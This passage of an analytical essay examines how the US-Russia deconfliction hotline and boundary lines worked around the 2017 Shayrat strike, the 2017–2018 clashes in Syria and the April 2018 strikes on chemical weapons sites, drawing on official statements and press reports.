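|---|---|---|
| Missiles | All 59 hit their targets (7 April); 57 of 59 targets struck (11 April) | 23 of 59 reached the base |
| Aircraft destroyed | About 20 | Six MiG-23s, in repair hangars |
| Runway | Not a target | Undamaged |
| Other damage | Missile systems, radars, hangars, fuel and ammunition stores | A radar station, a warehouse, a training building and a canteen |
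| Syrian casualties | No figure | Four dead, two missing, six burned |

Russia's count of 23 missiles reaching the base is hard to believe. It would mean that the other 36 came down elsewhere, and Konashenkov said that nobody knew where. Syria's state news agency reported that at least two fell on villages outside the base, which would still leave as many as 34 unaccounted for.

The Pentagon's figures also proved unreliable. On 7 April a briefer agreed that the strike had been 100% accurate, but four days later Votel gave a lower figure of 57 targets. Mattis announced that Syria had lost 20% of its operational aircraft, then told reporters that he "probably shouldn't have used the 20 percent". Officials had admitted from the start that they could not count exactly, because some aircraft were inside collapsed shelters. AFP's Syrian source said that nine planes were out of service, more than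 the Russians had conceded. The true number was probably between nine and 20, and some of those aircraft may have been unable to fly even before the strike.

On Friday afternoon, less than 24 hours after the attack, jets took off from Shayrat to bomb targets near Palmyra, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Syrian Jets Launch Strike Missions from Targeted Base*. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights could not tell whether the jets were Syrian or Russian. The following Monday, Mattis said Syria could no longer refuel or rearm aircraft there. That could be true if the crews had fuelled and armed the jets elsewhere or trucked in supplies, but the base was clearly in use. Thomas said this was "not really relevant" to the goal.

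An analyst at PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, argued that the American warning to Russia had ensured that the strike would do very little to Syria's military strength. This probably blames the warning too much, because the planners had already decided to hit only one of at least six airfields and to leave its runway alone. A surprise attack on the same 59 aim points would have caught more working jets on the ground, but it would also have killed more Syrian airmen and quite possibly some Russians. Missing those jets was a small loss for a strike meant only as punishment.

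Another drawback appeared within days. Syria moved most of its remaining aircraft to Khmeimim, the main Russian air base, according to The Moscow Times' *Syria Transfers Aircraft to Russian Base Following Trump Strike*, which cited the American broadcaster ABC. The Americans had shown how careful they would be around Russians, so Syrian jets were safest next to Russian ones.

### Moscow's response

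The Kremlin confirmed it had received the warning, but would not say whether it had evacuated anyone. Lavrov said by all accounts no Russians had been hurt. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, called the strike "aggression" against a sovereign state on a far-fetched pretext. Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev wrote on Facebook that it had put the United States "on the verge of military clashes with Russia". A joint command centre of Russian, Iranian and allied militia forces said the Americans had crossed "red lines", according to Fortune's *Assad Allies Say U.S. Attack on Syria Air Base Crosses 'Red Lines'* (2017).

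In practice Russia did much less. It promised to strengthen Syria's air defences, called for an emergency meeting of the Security Council and suspended the memorandum. Alexander Vershbow, a former American ambassador to Moscow, told the Los Angeles Times that the Russians would use very harsh language and then "try to draw a line around this incident". The PONARS analyst expected the same, as long as the Americans did not attack again. The analyst also thought the strike might help Moscow, because Russia could now talk about Syrian sovereignty instead of sarin, and Assad might be less inclined to embarrass Russia with another gas attack.

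Russian air defence crews did not fire at the missiles, although Konashenkov had warned the previous autumn that they might shoot to protect Syrian troops. They probably could not have stopped the attack. McDermott cites Russian specialists who explained that Tomahawks fly at 50 to 60 metres, so the curve of the earth hides them from a distant radar. The S-400, Russia's most advanced system in Syria, could engage such a missile only within about 40 kilometres, and it was around 200 kilometres from Shayrat. One retired Russian general said that the crews had not had "even a theoretical chance". The route appears to have kept the missiles away from the areas that Russia could defend, so the strike does not show whether the crews would have held their fire if the missiles had come within range.

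### The suspended memorandum

The Russian Foreign Ministry announced the suspension on 7 April, according to TASS's *Moscow suspends US-Russian memorandum on flight safety over Syria*. Konashenkov called the strike a "blatant violation" of the memorandum. The terms the Pentagon had listed in 2015 did not forbid an attack on Syrian forces, and the Americans had used the line to give notice. However, the memorandum's full text was still secret.

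The News International's *Pentagon urges Russia not to hang up military hotline* reports a senior American official as saying that the hotline itself was open at noon on Friday 7 April and that both sides had used it since the strike. Fox News reported that other officials had told the Associated Press that Russia had confirmed it would keep the line going. But Russia had said it would cut the connection from Saturday, so the line being open on Friday is little evidence that it stayed open.

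From Saturday, American officials said less about the line. Dunford's spokesman would not say whether the Russians were still answering the telephone. Tillerson said on Sunday that the line was open "as far as I know". On Monday a military spokesman said the United States could still deconflict with Russia, but it was unclear how, according to the Kyiv Post's *Reuters: US military still able to deconflict with Russia over Syria*. The same day The Washington Times reported that air commanders on both sides were in close contact. On Tuesday Votel declined to discuss the line. When a reporter asked whether that was because nobody was using it, he replied, "No. That's not what I'm saying."

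On Wednesday another spokesman, John Dorrian, hinted at why the military had said so little. He said that earlier public comment on the line had not been "a productive thing to do" and that the military would not go back to it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Each time the Americans announced that the line was working, they made the Russian government look as if it had not carried out its threat, and might have pushed it into doing so. Most likely Russia suspended the memorandum as a political document while its officers in Syria kept answering the phone, and the Americans kept quiet to make that easier. Weiss and Ng's finding that the line never shut down fits this, though nearly all the evidence comes from American officials.

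Tillerson visited Moscow that week. After the talks on 12 April, Lavrov said Putin was willing to reinstate the air-safety agreement if the United States limited itself to terrorist targets and did not hit Assad again, according to *12 Takeaways From Tillerson's Moscow Visit* (Bodner, 2017). Weiss and Ng's Carnegie Endowment study describes how Putin similarly kept closer military cooperation on offer, partly as leverage over Washington. The air-safety agreement was weak leverage because Russian pilots needed the deconfliction line as much as American pilots did.

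On 25 April, *Russia Restores Syria Flight Safety Memorandum with the US* (Dombe, 2017) relayed a report in the Russian newspaper Izvestia that Moscow had already restored the memorandum at Tillerson's request. Trump and Putin spoke by telephone on 2 May (MPR News, *In phone discussion, Trump and Putin signal new effort to cooperate on Syria*, 2017). According to TASS, Gerasimov and Dunford officially confirmed on 6 May that they were ready to resume their commitments under the memorandum "in full". The phrase suggests that the two militaries had been keeping some of those commitments all along.

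By then Russia had a new reason to want the arrangement to work. Its plan for safe zones in Syria was due to take effect on the day of the generals' call, according to Military Times (2017), and the generals discussed further measures to avoid clashes. Washington had still not publicly promised to leave Assad alone.

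## April 2017 to February 2018: clashes that the hotline did and did not prevent

On 18 May 2017, less than two weeks after the memorandum came back into force, American aircraft again bombed Assad's side, attacking a column of pro-government fighters near al-Tanf, the desert outpost that Russian aircraft had bombed a year earlier. More clashes followed over the next nine months because American-backed and Russian-backed forces were advancing from opposite sides into territory that the Islamic State was losing.

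Preventing clashes by telephone was harder than warning the Russians before the strike on Shayrat, when they only had to keep their own people out of the way. After that strike, the Americans were usually asking the Russians to stop someone else, such as a Syrian pilot, an Iranian-backed militia or a company of mercenaries.

### Al-Tanf, May and June 2017

American and British troops were training Syrian fighters at al-Tanf, and the United States and Russia had agreed on a protected zone with a 55-kilometre radius around the base. Weiss and Ng report that Russia promised to respect American control of the zone, and the Americans promised not to support rebel attacks on the Syrian government from inside it. Some rebels still used the zone as a refuge and staging area. One American official admitted that Damascus probably saw the Americans as "duplicitous and liars".

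In mid-May a Syrian column with tanks drove into the zone, and American officers used the deconfliction line to ask the Russians for help. According to CENTCOM's *Coalition statement on At Tanf garrison* (2017), the coalition attacked only after "apparent Russian attempts" to turn the column back had failed, and after it had made a show of force from the air and fired warning shots. Mattis said afterwards that the United States was not increasing its role in the civil war but would defend its troops, according to KTVU's *US airstrike hits pro-Assad forces in Syria*.

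On 6 June a second force entered the zone, with more than 60 soldiers, a tank, artillery and anti-aircraft weapons. The coalition gave several warnings over the hotline, then destroyed two artillery pieces and an anti-aircraft weapon and damaged the tank, according to CENTCOM's *Coalition statement on actions near At Tanf, Syria* (2017). A coalition spokesman told Interfax (2017) that the hotline connected only the Russians and the coalition. A hotline warning meant for a Syrian or militia commander therefore went first to a Russian officer, who had to pass it on to someone who might not take Russian orders.

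Two days later the Americans hit two armed pickup trucks near the base. A drone about the size of an American Predator then dropped a bomb on a coalition patrol outside the zone. The bomb failed to explode, and an American aircraft shot the drone down. At a Department of Defense briefing that day, the coalition's spokesman, Colonel Ryan Dillon, confirmed that this was the first time pro-government forces there had fired on the coalition. The Americans had attacked the earlier columns because of where they were and what they were carrying.

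On 9 June the Pentagon's spokesman, Davis, called Russia "very helpful" and said that the calm around al-Tanf was largely due to Russian efforts with the Iranian-backed militias, according to AFP's *Pentagon praises 'very helpful' Russia in southern Syria* (2017). He said the two militaries had talked on the hotline and at senior levels. But on 20 June an American F-15E shot down another armed drone approaching coalition troops north-east of al-Tanf, according to CENTCOM's *Coalition shoots down armed UAV in Syria* (2017). Russia seems to have influenced these forces without commanding them.

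Russia also threatened to attack al-Tanf, according to a Stanley Center essay by Hamilton, the colonel who set up the ground-operations cell. He gives no exact date, but places the threat a few weeks before he left for the Middle East that summer. Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, who commanded the Russian forces in Syria, telephoned Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, the coalition commander, at night and told him to evacuate al-Tanf within 48 hours or Russian forces would attack. Townsend asked, "Are we going to talk or are we going to fight?" He said that if the answer was fight, he would hang up and tell his commander at al-Tanf to prepare. Zarudnitsky said he preferred to talk, and the Russians did not attack.

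Hamilton thinks the Russians tested American limits and stopped when they found that the Americans had a clear interest and the will to defend it. Zarudnitsky may also have been bluffing from the start. Either way, he commanded the forces he was threatening to use, so the matter was settled once he backed down.

### The Euphrates line

By the summer of 2017 the two militaries were also relying on lines on the map. They had started drawing these lines case by case in 2016, reportedly at a Russian official's suggestion, and then made a series of agreements, according to Weiss and Ng. South of the town of Tabqa, the boundary broadly followed the Euphrates. The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led force that the United States armed and advised, took the east bank, and Assad's army and its allies took the west. The Americans kept two areas west of the river, at al-Tanf and around Tabqa.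 At the end of August Townsend said the two militaries had still not agreed on all of the line, according to Air Force Times' *US talks to Russia daily as ISIS battle begins shift to Euphrates* (2017).

American officials called both the boundary and the telephone link the "deconfliction line". In February 2018 even Mattis needed a moment to realise that a reporter was asking him about the telephone.

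With a boundary, the two sides did not need much coordination until someone decided to cross it, Mattis said in the Department of Defense's *On the Record Press Gaggle by Secretary James N. Mattis*. An officer watching radar could also see a crossing without having to trust what the other side said about its plans.

### The Su-22, June 2017

The first serious fight over the boundary came near Tabqa, where a short stretch of it ran east to west on land. At about 4:30 pm on 18 June, pro-government forces attacked the town of Ja'Din, about two kilometres on the SDF's side, and drove the SDF out. Coalition aircraft stopped the advance with a show of force, and coalition officers telephoned the Russians to try to stop the shooting. At 6:43 pm a Syrian Su-22 dropped bombs near SDF fighters, and an American F/A-18E immediately shot it down. This account comes from CENTCOM's *Coalition Defends Partner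 Forces from Syrian Fighter Jet Attack* (2017).

The Russian Defence Ministry called the shootdown "military aggression" and said the Su-22 had been supporting Syrian troops against the Islamic State. It also said the coalition had not used the telephone line to prevent an incident in the air, according to TASS's *Russia cuts deconfliction channel with Washington after US downs Syrian jet* (2017). The two sides' accounts of the telephone line are compatible, because the coalition said it had called about the fighting on the ground and did not claim to have warned anyone that it was about to shoot down a Syrian jet. If the F/A-18 fired as soon as the bombs fell, there was hardly time for such a warning.

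On 19 June Moscow announced, for the second time in eleven weeks, that it was ending its work under the memorandum. It added that Russian air defences would track any coalition aircraft or drone west of the Euphrates "as air targets", but did not say that they would shoot. Australia suspended its air strikes in Syria the next day, according to WGBH's *Australia Halts Airstrikes in Syria After Russian Military Threat* (2017). The Americans moved some aircraft to safer positions but kept flying. Weiss and Ng found that Russian crews in Syria seldom aimed their targeting radars at other countries' jets.

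The two militaries kept using the telephone line this time too. On the morning of the announcement Dunford said that they had been talking "over the last few hours", though he also spoke of working to "reestablish deconfliction", according to Defense News' *Dunford communication with Russia still open after Syria shootdown*. On 23 June Dillon said both sides had used the line in the past two days. He strongly implied that Russia had used it to announce that its ships were firing six cruise missiles into Syria, according to the Washington Examiner's *US says it's still talking to Russia over the Syria deconfliction hotline* (2017).

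This fits Weiss and Ng's finding that Russia's announced suspensions never shut the hotline, though the evidence here also comes mostly from Americans. Russia had good reason to keep calling, because cruise missiles fired without notice into airspace full of coalition aircraft could have caused an accident.

The call on 18 June did not stop the Syrian attack. The Russians had up to two hours to pass the message to the Syrian air force, but it is unclear whether they did, or whether the Syrians would have obeyed.

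### Deir ez-Zor, September 2017

In August, Syrian troops with Russian support advanced on Deir ez-Zor, on the west bank of the Euphrates, where the Islamic State had besieged two army garrisons for three years. The new Russian commander, Colonel General Sergei Surovikin, told Townsend that he needed a "zone of exclusive operations" on the east bank, 30 kilometres deep and 130 kilometres long. He said that Russian special forces were already there and that the SDF should stay away. Townsend acknowledged the operation but ignored the demand. When the SDF began advancing down the east bank in early September, the Russians extended their claim to the Iraqi border, according to *Russian and American De-confliction Efforts in Syria* (Hamilton, 2018).

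The Russians then began what the Americans called "dirt strikes", firing artillery or missiles into the ground just in front of the advancing SDF. According to Hamilton's Stanley Center essay, the Russian headquarters would call or email to say that it believed the Islamic State was in a certain area and that it planned to strike there. The Americans would answer that the SDF and American troops were there and ask the Russians to cancel, but the Russians usually struck anyway.

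At 3:30 am on 16 September 2017, Russian forces hit a position east of the Euphrates where, according to the coalition, they knew coalition advisers were with the SDF. The strike wounded several SDF fighters but no advisers, according to CENTCOM's *Russian Strike Wounds Syrian Democratic Forces Troops* (2017). The SDF counted six wounded, according to The Globe Post (2017), while Hamilton gives ten and dates the strike a day later. Moscow denied responsibility, according to Moussaoui's *US-backed force says hit by Russian, regime strikes in east Syria* (2017). Weiss and Ng write that American officers had tried to use the hotline to stop the attack but failed.

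Russia carried out these strikes itself, so the American warnings could not have been lost on the way to a Syrian or militia commander. The Russians knew who was there and wanted the SDF to stop. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *U.S. Troops Injured in Altercation with Russian Forces* (2020), Hamilton said that in 2017 the Russians deliberately escalated against America's partners but tended to be careful when American troops were present. The strike of 16 September fits this only if the Russians meant to miss the advisers, which would have been very risky at night.

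The Americans then told the Russians that any strike on the SDF might lead to direct combat with the United States. Brett McGurk, the American envoy to the coalition, later summed up the message about the river as "If you cross that river, we'll kill you". Dunford and Gerasimov agreed to leave ground deconfliction to their commanders in the region, Surovikin and Townsend's successor, Lieutenant General Paul Funk.

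Delegations from the two militaries met in Amman, Jordan, in mid-September. The night before, Russian and Syrian forces crossed the Euphrates just south of Deir ez-Zor so that any new boundary would have to account for them. The Americans let them keep a few square kilometres on the east bank on condition that they did not expand the area. The Russians gained something by escalating, but much less than they had demanded.

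At a second round of talks in October, the two sides extended the line along the river to the Iraqi border and agreed that aircraft could cross it if they deconflicted first. The Russians asked the American linguists to translate the agreement into Russian. Hamilton recalls that the Russians turned up the next morning visibly hungover, barely looked at the translation and said it was acceptable. Neither government had approved the agreement by the time the fighting reached the border, but both sides mostly kept to it.

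In November American and Russian officers agreed on the extended line and on advance notice before any river crossing. Notice could make a crossing routine, so an unannounced one gave the other side reason for alarm, though it still had to guess why the aircraft had come. By the coalition's count, Russian and Syrian aircraft kept flying east of the river six to eight times a day, about a tenth of all flights. One Russian Su-25 nearly collided with an American F-22 that had intercepted it. A coalition spokesman said that his pilots found it hard to tell whether the Russians were testing them or making honest mistakes, and that the greatest worry was shooting down a Russian aircraft. Close calls became rarer in early 2018, mainly because Russian aircraft had moved to the fighting in the north-west.

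### The Conoco plant, 7 February 2018

The deadliest clash started from the box on the east bank. About 30 American special operations soldiers were working with the SDF at an outpost near Deir ez-Zor, eight kilometres east of the agreed line. The outpost was beside a gas plant once run by the American company Conoco. In early February the soldiers watched a force gather nearby. It included Syrian soldiers and militiamen, but American officials said that most were Russian mercenaries, probably from the Wagner Group, a private military company controlled by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to Putin.

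Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian said in CENTCOM's *Department Of Defense Press Briefing by Lieutenant General Harrigian* (2018) that the coalition had reminded the Russians about the outpost in the week before the attack. Russian officers replied that they did not control the fighters, although the Americans could hear the fighters speaking Russian on the radio, according to a New York Times reconstruction based partly on Pentagon documents and republished by SBS as *How a four-hour battle between Russian mercenaries and US commandos unfolded*.

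By the early evening of 7 February, more than 500 men and 27 vehicles had gathered near the plant. The force attacked at about 10:30 pm with tanks, artillery and mortars. For the first fifteen minutes, American officers telephoned the Russians and urged them to stop the attack. The Americans then fired warning shots, and when the force kept coming, they attacked it for about three hours with drones, jets, B-52 bombers, gunships, helicopters and rocket artillery. The Americans stopped firing when the attackers retreated, and watched them come back for their dead.

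The battle wounded one SDF fighter and no Americans. The Pentagon first estimated that about 100 attackers had died, but its later documents put the number at 200 to 300. Russian officials initially acknowledged only four dead Russian citizens but conceded there might be dozens more. The Kremlin emphasised that no members of its armed forces had died, according to Just Security's *The Early Edition* (2018).

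It is still unclear whether the Russian officers on the telephone were telling the truth. Mattis said in late March that he thought they were and that he had no evidence to the contrary (Department of Defense, *Media Availability with Secretary Mattis at the Pentagon*). Hamilton thought Russia had probably approved the attack or at least known about it beforehand, and that using mercenaries let Moscow deny involvement if it went wrong. Weiss and Ng cite reports that American intelligence had intercepted Prigozhin saying that a Russian minister had approved the attack, and other reports of a rivalry between Prigozhin and the Defence Ministry over state contracts. A company linked to Prigozhin was entitled to a quarter of the output from oil and gas facilities it secured, so the mercenaries had a commercial reason to want the plant. Weiss and Ng concluded that there was not enough public evidence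 to settle the matter.

These explanations are compatible. A minister could have approved the plan without telling the officers at Khmeimim, so what they told the Americans would have been honest but unhelpful. Or the officers may have known about the plan and decided to let a rival's men suffer the consequences.

### Did the line fail at the Conoco plant?

Mattis thought the hotline had served its purpose, which was to keep the United States and Russia from fighting each other. "You can't ask Russia to deconflict something they don't control," he told reporters in the Department of Defense's *Media Availability with Secretary Mattis*. Russia did not retaliate with force, although American officers later accused its forces of jamming the communications of American drones and gunships. On this view, the hotline's greatest success came on the worst night of the Russian intervention, when hundreds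 of men died but the fighting did not spread.

The calls probably helped contain the battle. Before American commanders sent in aircraft, the Russian headquarters told them that the opposing fighters were not its men. Mattis later told senators that the Russian high command had given this assurance, and that his direction was for the force, "then, to be annihilated". The word "then" suggests that the Russian answer affected how hard the Americans hit. The denial also made it awkward for Moscow to retaliate on behalf of soldiers it had just disowned.

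But the Americans would have fired back without any call. Harrigian said the rules for self-defence left that decision to the commander on the ground. Russian law forbade private military companies, and the Kremlin used Wagner so that it could deny involvement, so it would probably have disowned the dead even without a call. American restraint afterwards may have mattered as much. The Americans did not pursue the attackers across the river, and Mattis said the United States would not broaden the war.

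The hotline therefore failed to prevent the battle but helped somewhat to contain it. Mattis is right that nobody should blame the hotline for mercenaries whom the officers at Khmeimim could not command. But for the same reason, it offered no protection against a patron that could choose which of its fighters to acknowledge.

### When a warning worked

About six weeks after the battle, another group of what Mattis called "Russian elements" moved out of the box on the east bank and came too close to American positions. This time Dunford spoke to Gerasimov, and the group fell back. The Americans also pulled back slightly. A reporter asked Mattis whether this meant that such forces were under Russian control. "I believe they are," he said.

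| Episode | Did Russia control the force? | Did Russia want to avoid the clash? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns near al-Tanf, May and June 2017 | Partly | Apparently | Columns stayed until the coalition struck; brief calm later |
| Russian ultimatum over al-Tanf, 2017 | Yes | Yes, after Townsend's reply | No attack |
| Su-22, June 2017 | Unclear | Unclear | Syrian jet bombed anyway |
| Strike on the SDF, September 2017 | Yes | No | Russia struck anyway |
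| Conoco plant, February 2018 | Disputed | Disputed | Attack went ahead |
| Advance from the box, March 2018 | Yes, according to Mattis | Yes | Force fell back |

Warnings worked when Russia controlled the force and wanted to avoid a fight, but not otherwise. The two bombings in 2016 also fit this pattern.

Six cases is a small sample, and some of the judgements in the table are circular. Mattis inferred that Russia controlled the group in March partly from the fact that it withdrew. If the February force had turned back after a phone call, observers would have concluded that Russia controlled it too.

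Russia's wish to avoid a fight could also change. Zarudnitsky lost interest in attacking al-Tanf when Townsend offered to fight him, and the Russians agreed to meet in Amman after the Americans threatened direct combat. By the time Dunford called Gerasimov in March, the Russians also knew what had happened to the last force that ignored a warning.

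## April 2018: the strike on three chemical weapons sites

On 13 March 2018, shortly before he and Dunford kept their forces apart on the Euphrates, Gerasimov publicly threatened retaliation if an American strike on Syria endangered the lives of Russian servicemen. He said Russia would retaliate against "both the missiles and missile launchers" (The Moscow Times, 2018). The launchers would be crewed American ships and bombers.

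Gerasimov's threat applied only if official Russian forces were in danger, not private contractors like those who had died near the Conoco plant five weeks earlier, according to The National Interest's *Russia Sends a Chilling Warning to America over Syria*. He did not promise to defend Assad, but he said that Russian advisers and military police were serving alongside Syrian troops, so American planners could not assume that a Syrian base had no Russians on it.

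On 10 April, three days after the chemical attack on Douma, Russia's ambassador to Lebanon made a much broader threat. Alexander Zasypkin told a Lebanese television channel that Russia would shoot down any American missiles and hit the places they were fired from, according to Reuters' *Any U.S. Missiles Fired at Syria Will Be Shot Down* (2018). He said he was referring to statements by Putin and Gerasimov, but he left out Gerasimov's condition. Meduza's *Russia threatens to retaliate against any U.S. missile strikes in Syria* (2018) reported a suggestion by The Guardian's Moscow correspondent that Zasypkin may have improvised. That seems likely, because an ambassador in Beirut would be an odd choice to announce that Russia was ready to fight the US Navy, and in the same interview he said that a clash "should be ruled out", according to WHYY's *Trump tells Russia*.

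Trump replied to the ambassador's version on Twitter on 11 April. He wrote that Russia had vowed to shoot down every missile, and added, "Get ready Russia, because they will be coming, nice and new and 'smart!'" DW's *Trump tells Russia missiles fired at Syria 'will be coming'* (2018) printed the full text. The tweet publicly committed Trump to firing missiles even if Russia tried to shoot them all down, which the Russian General Staff had not threatened to do.

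Two defence officials said Trump's threats that week had all but guaranteed an attack (Cooper, 2018, *Mattis Wanted Congressional Approval Before Striking Syria. He Was Overruled*). The threats also gave Syria several days to prepare. By 12 April, Assad was moving warplanes under the protection of Russian air defences (Nissenbaum and Lubold, 2018, *U.S., France and Britain Craft Broad Plans for Strike on Syria*).

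### Choosing a small strike

Mattis gave the White House three options, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Trump Bowed to Pentagon Restraint on Syria Strikes* (Lubold and Nissenbaum, 2018). The smallest was an attack on a narrow set of chemical weapons sites. The middle option added other military targets. The largest aimed to cripple Assad's armed forces and could have included strikes on Russian air defences in Syria, according to a summary of the Journal's report in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Persuaded Trump to Tone Down Syria Strikes*. This option would have been three times the size of the attack that took place, according to Fox News' *Lawmakers have mixed reactions to US-led Syria strikes*. Trump at first favoured a much bigger attack than the one he ordered.

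Under the largest option, the United States would have broken both promises it made to Russia in 2017 by deliberately attacking Russian forces and trying to destroy the army that kept Assad in power. The attack would also have met Gerasimov's condition for firing at American ships.

John Bolton, who had become national security adviser that week, wanted to do "ruinous" damage to Assad's military, according to *John Bolton wanted a massive bombing raid in Syria. Trump said no* (Beauchamp, 2018). In his memoir, Bolton complained that Mattis had pushed for an "innocuous" response and had "stacked the options presented to Trump in ways that left little real choice" (both quoted in The National Interest's *Was General "Mad Dog" Mattis Soft on Iran?*). Bolton had plenty of grievances against Mattis, but officials who spoke more approvingly also told reporters that Mattis had got the strike he wanted.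 If Mattis did offer an attack on Russian air defences, he may have included it mainly to make the smaller options look moderate.

The administration disputed parts of this story. On the night of the strike, Mattis said that chemical weapons sites "were the only targets that we were examining", which seems to conflict with the three options the Journal reported, unless he meant the final list. Six days later his spokeswoman, Dana White, called some of the reporting about Mattis and the White House "just false" but didn't say which parts. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said in a television interview that he had persuaded Trump to limit the strikes to chemical weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *On Syria, Jim Mattis pushed Trump to the 'Goldilocks zone'* (2018). Macron and Mattis could both have argued for that limit.

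Cooper gives the clearest account of why the strike was limited. Trump wanted to back up his posts with action, his advisers warned him that too aggressive a response could start a wider war with Russia, and the limited strike was the compromise. Officials told her that Trump wanted to look tough but did not particularly want to bring Russia into the war. "He just wants the big show," said Derek Chollet, a Pentagon official under Obama, who thought that Mattis had been "pushing on an open door". So fear of Russia probably shaped the target list, but it is impossible to tell whether Gerasimov's threat added much to the Americans' existing fear of killing Russians.

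### What the Russians knew beforehand

About an hour after the missiles landed, Dunford told reporters that the Americans had used their normal deconfliction channels to deal with airspace. He said they had not coordinated the strikes with Russia, "nor did we pre-notify them", according to the Department of Defense transcript, *Briefing by Secretary Mattis on U.S. Strikes in Syria*. When reporters asked again, he agreed that the Americans had told the Russians they would be operating in the airspace, but had not told them the targets. The air operations centre in Qatar had passed the message. He said officers there exchanged such information every day and night, so the Russians "may not have found anything unusual" about it.

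The next day Jon Huntsman, the American ambassador in Moscow, made it sound more like a warning. He said the United States had "communicated with the Russian Federation" before acting, to reduce the danger to Russians and civilians, according to Xinhua (2018). The French defence minister, Florence Parly, went further, saying that France did not want a confrontation and that it and its allies had therefore "ensured the Russians were warned beforehand", according to Gulf Times.

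A source in Macron's office gave a slightly different account, in a Reuters report carried by Mediapart's *France warns more strikes will meet any further use of chemical arms*. The source said Macron had spoken to Putin by telephone on Friday 13 April without telling him that the allies would strike that night. Contacts with the Russian military came "once the operation had been kicked off" and were meant to avoid hitting Russians by accident. Parly said these contacts were the warning she meant, though they sound too late to be one.

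A missile attack begins long before the missiles land. Lieutenant General Kenneth McKenzie, the director of the Joint Staff, said at the Pentagon on 14 April that tanker and intelligence aircraft had taken off several hours before the missiles landed, and that the busiest period began about two hours before (transcript in Department of Defense, 2018). An officer who called the Russians when the first tankers were in the air would therefore have called after the operation started but before the strike.

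On 20 April, Lavrov also said that generals had been in contact with the coalition's leadership before the strikes, and that the Russians had told them "where our red lines are, including red lines on the ground, geographically", according to The Daily Tribune's *Russia*. He said the results showed that the Americans had not crossed those lines.

| Question | American officials | French officials | Lavrov |
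|---|---|---|---|
| Did the two sides talk before the missiles landed? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did anyone tell the Russians that a strike was coming? | No, according to Dunford | Yes, according to Parly | Did not say |
| Did anyone give the Russians the targets? | No | Did not say | Did not say |
| Did generals talk? | Would not say | Did not say | Yes |

Most of these statements are consistent with each other. American officers gave the Russians some information about airspace before the missiles landed, without naming targets. Dunford called this deconfliction, Huntsman called it communication, and Parly called it a warning. OSW's *Russian reactions to the air raids on Syria* (2018), an analysis from a Polish research institute, likewise reports that the Russians heard of the attack through military channels just before it happened, with no indication of the targets.

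Lavrov's claim does not contradict Dunford's either. Dunford denied only having told the Russians about the strike, and by Lavrov's account it was the Russians who told the Americans where not to bomb. Putin had complained in 2015 that the Americans would not give Russia the same kind of information.

Dunford and Parly still disagree about whether the Russians were told of the strike in advance. If Dunford described the calls correctly, the callers reserved airspace without giving a reason, which is not pre-notification of a strike, and Parly exaggerated. Alternatively, a French officer may have told the Russians more than the American officers did, since Parly spoke of France acting "with our allies". None of the governments has published the words or the time of any call.

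It is also unclear whether Dunford himself spoke to Gerasimov. When a reporter asked him directly, he answered by talking about deconfliction channels. McKenzie, asked the next morning, said he could give no information about a conversation the chairman "may or may not have had". Lavrov's reference to contacts between generals suggests that generals from the two sides did talk, but they could have been the commanders in the region.

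Each government had a reason to describe the calls as it did. Congress still banned military cooperation with Russia, and the Pentagon did not want to look as if it had asked permission. McKenzie said that the Russians had no "veto" over American actions. Macron was due to visit Russia the following month, and a warning made the French attack look considerate. Lavrov could present American caution as obedience to Russian limits. An Associated Press report in The Garden Island summarised him as saying that the United States had "sought out" Moscow's positions. No American official confirmed this claim.

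Dunford was probably wrong to suggest that the Russians might have noticed nothing unusual. Trump had been promising missiles for days. According to a Department of Defense briefing on 19 April, the Russians had air defence radars scanning and an air defence aircraft up during the attack. The transcript calls it a "main state" aircraft, almost certainly a mishearing of Mainstay, NATO's name for a Russian radar plane. Crews with a radar plane in the air at four in the morning were expecting something, though Trump's posts alone would have given them enough reason to.

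So the Russians formally received less notice of this strike than of the smaller one on Shayrat, when American officers reportedly named the base. The choice of targets may explain the difference. Russians were living at Shayrat in 2017, so the Americans had to tell them to keep clear. In 2018 Mattis and Dunford chose sites where they did not expect Russians to be. Naming those sites would have protected few Russians and might have given the Syrians time to empty them.

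### The attack

The missiles landed at about 4:00 am on 14 April in Syria (9:00 pm on 13 April in Washington). American, British and French forces fired 105 missiles at three sites, McKenzie said at the Department of Defense briefing that morning.

| Target | Weapons | What the Americans said was there |
|---|---|---|
| Barzeh research centre, Damascus | 76: 57 Tomahawks and 19 American air-launched missiles | Research, production and testing of chemical and biological weapons |
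| Him Shinshar storage site, west of Homs | 22: 9 Tomahawks, 8 British and 5 French missiles | The main stock of equipment for making sarin |
| Him Shinshar bunker, about 7 km away | 7 French missiles | Equipment store and command post |

The allies fired 105 weapons, about 80% more than the 59 missiles fired at Shayrat the year before, though Mattis said they had used "a little over double" the number. The United States fired 85 of the 105, about 44% more than it had fired at Shayrat, and Britain and France fired the other 20.

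The missiles came from several directions, which McKenzie said overwhelmed Syria's air defences. A cruiser and a destroyer fired 37 Tomahawks from the Red Sea, and another destroyer fired 23 from the northern end of the Persian Gulf. Fighters escorted two B-1 bombers to their launch point, and the bombers fired 19 missiles. British and French aircraft also fired missiles. Only nine missiles came from vessels in the Mediterranean, six from an American submarine and three from a French frigate.

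This arrangement also made it harder for Russia to carry out Gerasimov's threat against launchers. The press had been watching the USS Donald Cook, an American destroyer in the eastern Mediterranean, where Russia had two frigates, but the destroyer did not fire. The American vessels that fired were in other seas or submerged. McKenzie said that Russian ships had never threatened the Donald Cook and had behaved professionally, and he denied that the public threats had affected planning. But American fighters were flying over the destroyer that night, so someone had at least considered that Russia might attack it.

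At Shayrat in 2017, the United States had attacked aircraft and supplies and avoided a building that might have contained sarin. In 2018 it attacked laboratories and storage sites, and did not attack the military units it held responsible for Douma, according to Cooper. McKenzie thought there were probably some chemical agents at Barzeh, in a built-up part of Damascus. He said specialists had modelled how a cloud of gas might spread and had chosen weapons and an angle of attack to prevent such a cloud.

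Nobody reported people falling ill from escaping gas, and on 19 April McKenzie treated this as evidence that the modelling had worked. A reporter pointed out that there might have been no chemical weapons at the sites. McKenzie conceded that he could not be completely certain, but said the intelligence strongly suggested there had been some. The lack of reported illness fits either explanation. The Syrians had also had a week to carry away anything portable. McKenzie accepted that people might have left the buildings, but said much of the equipment could not be moved. He thought its loss would set the programme back by years.

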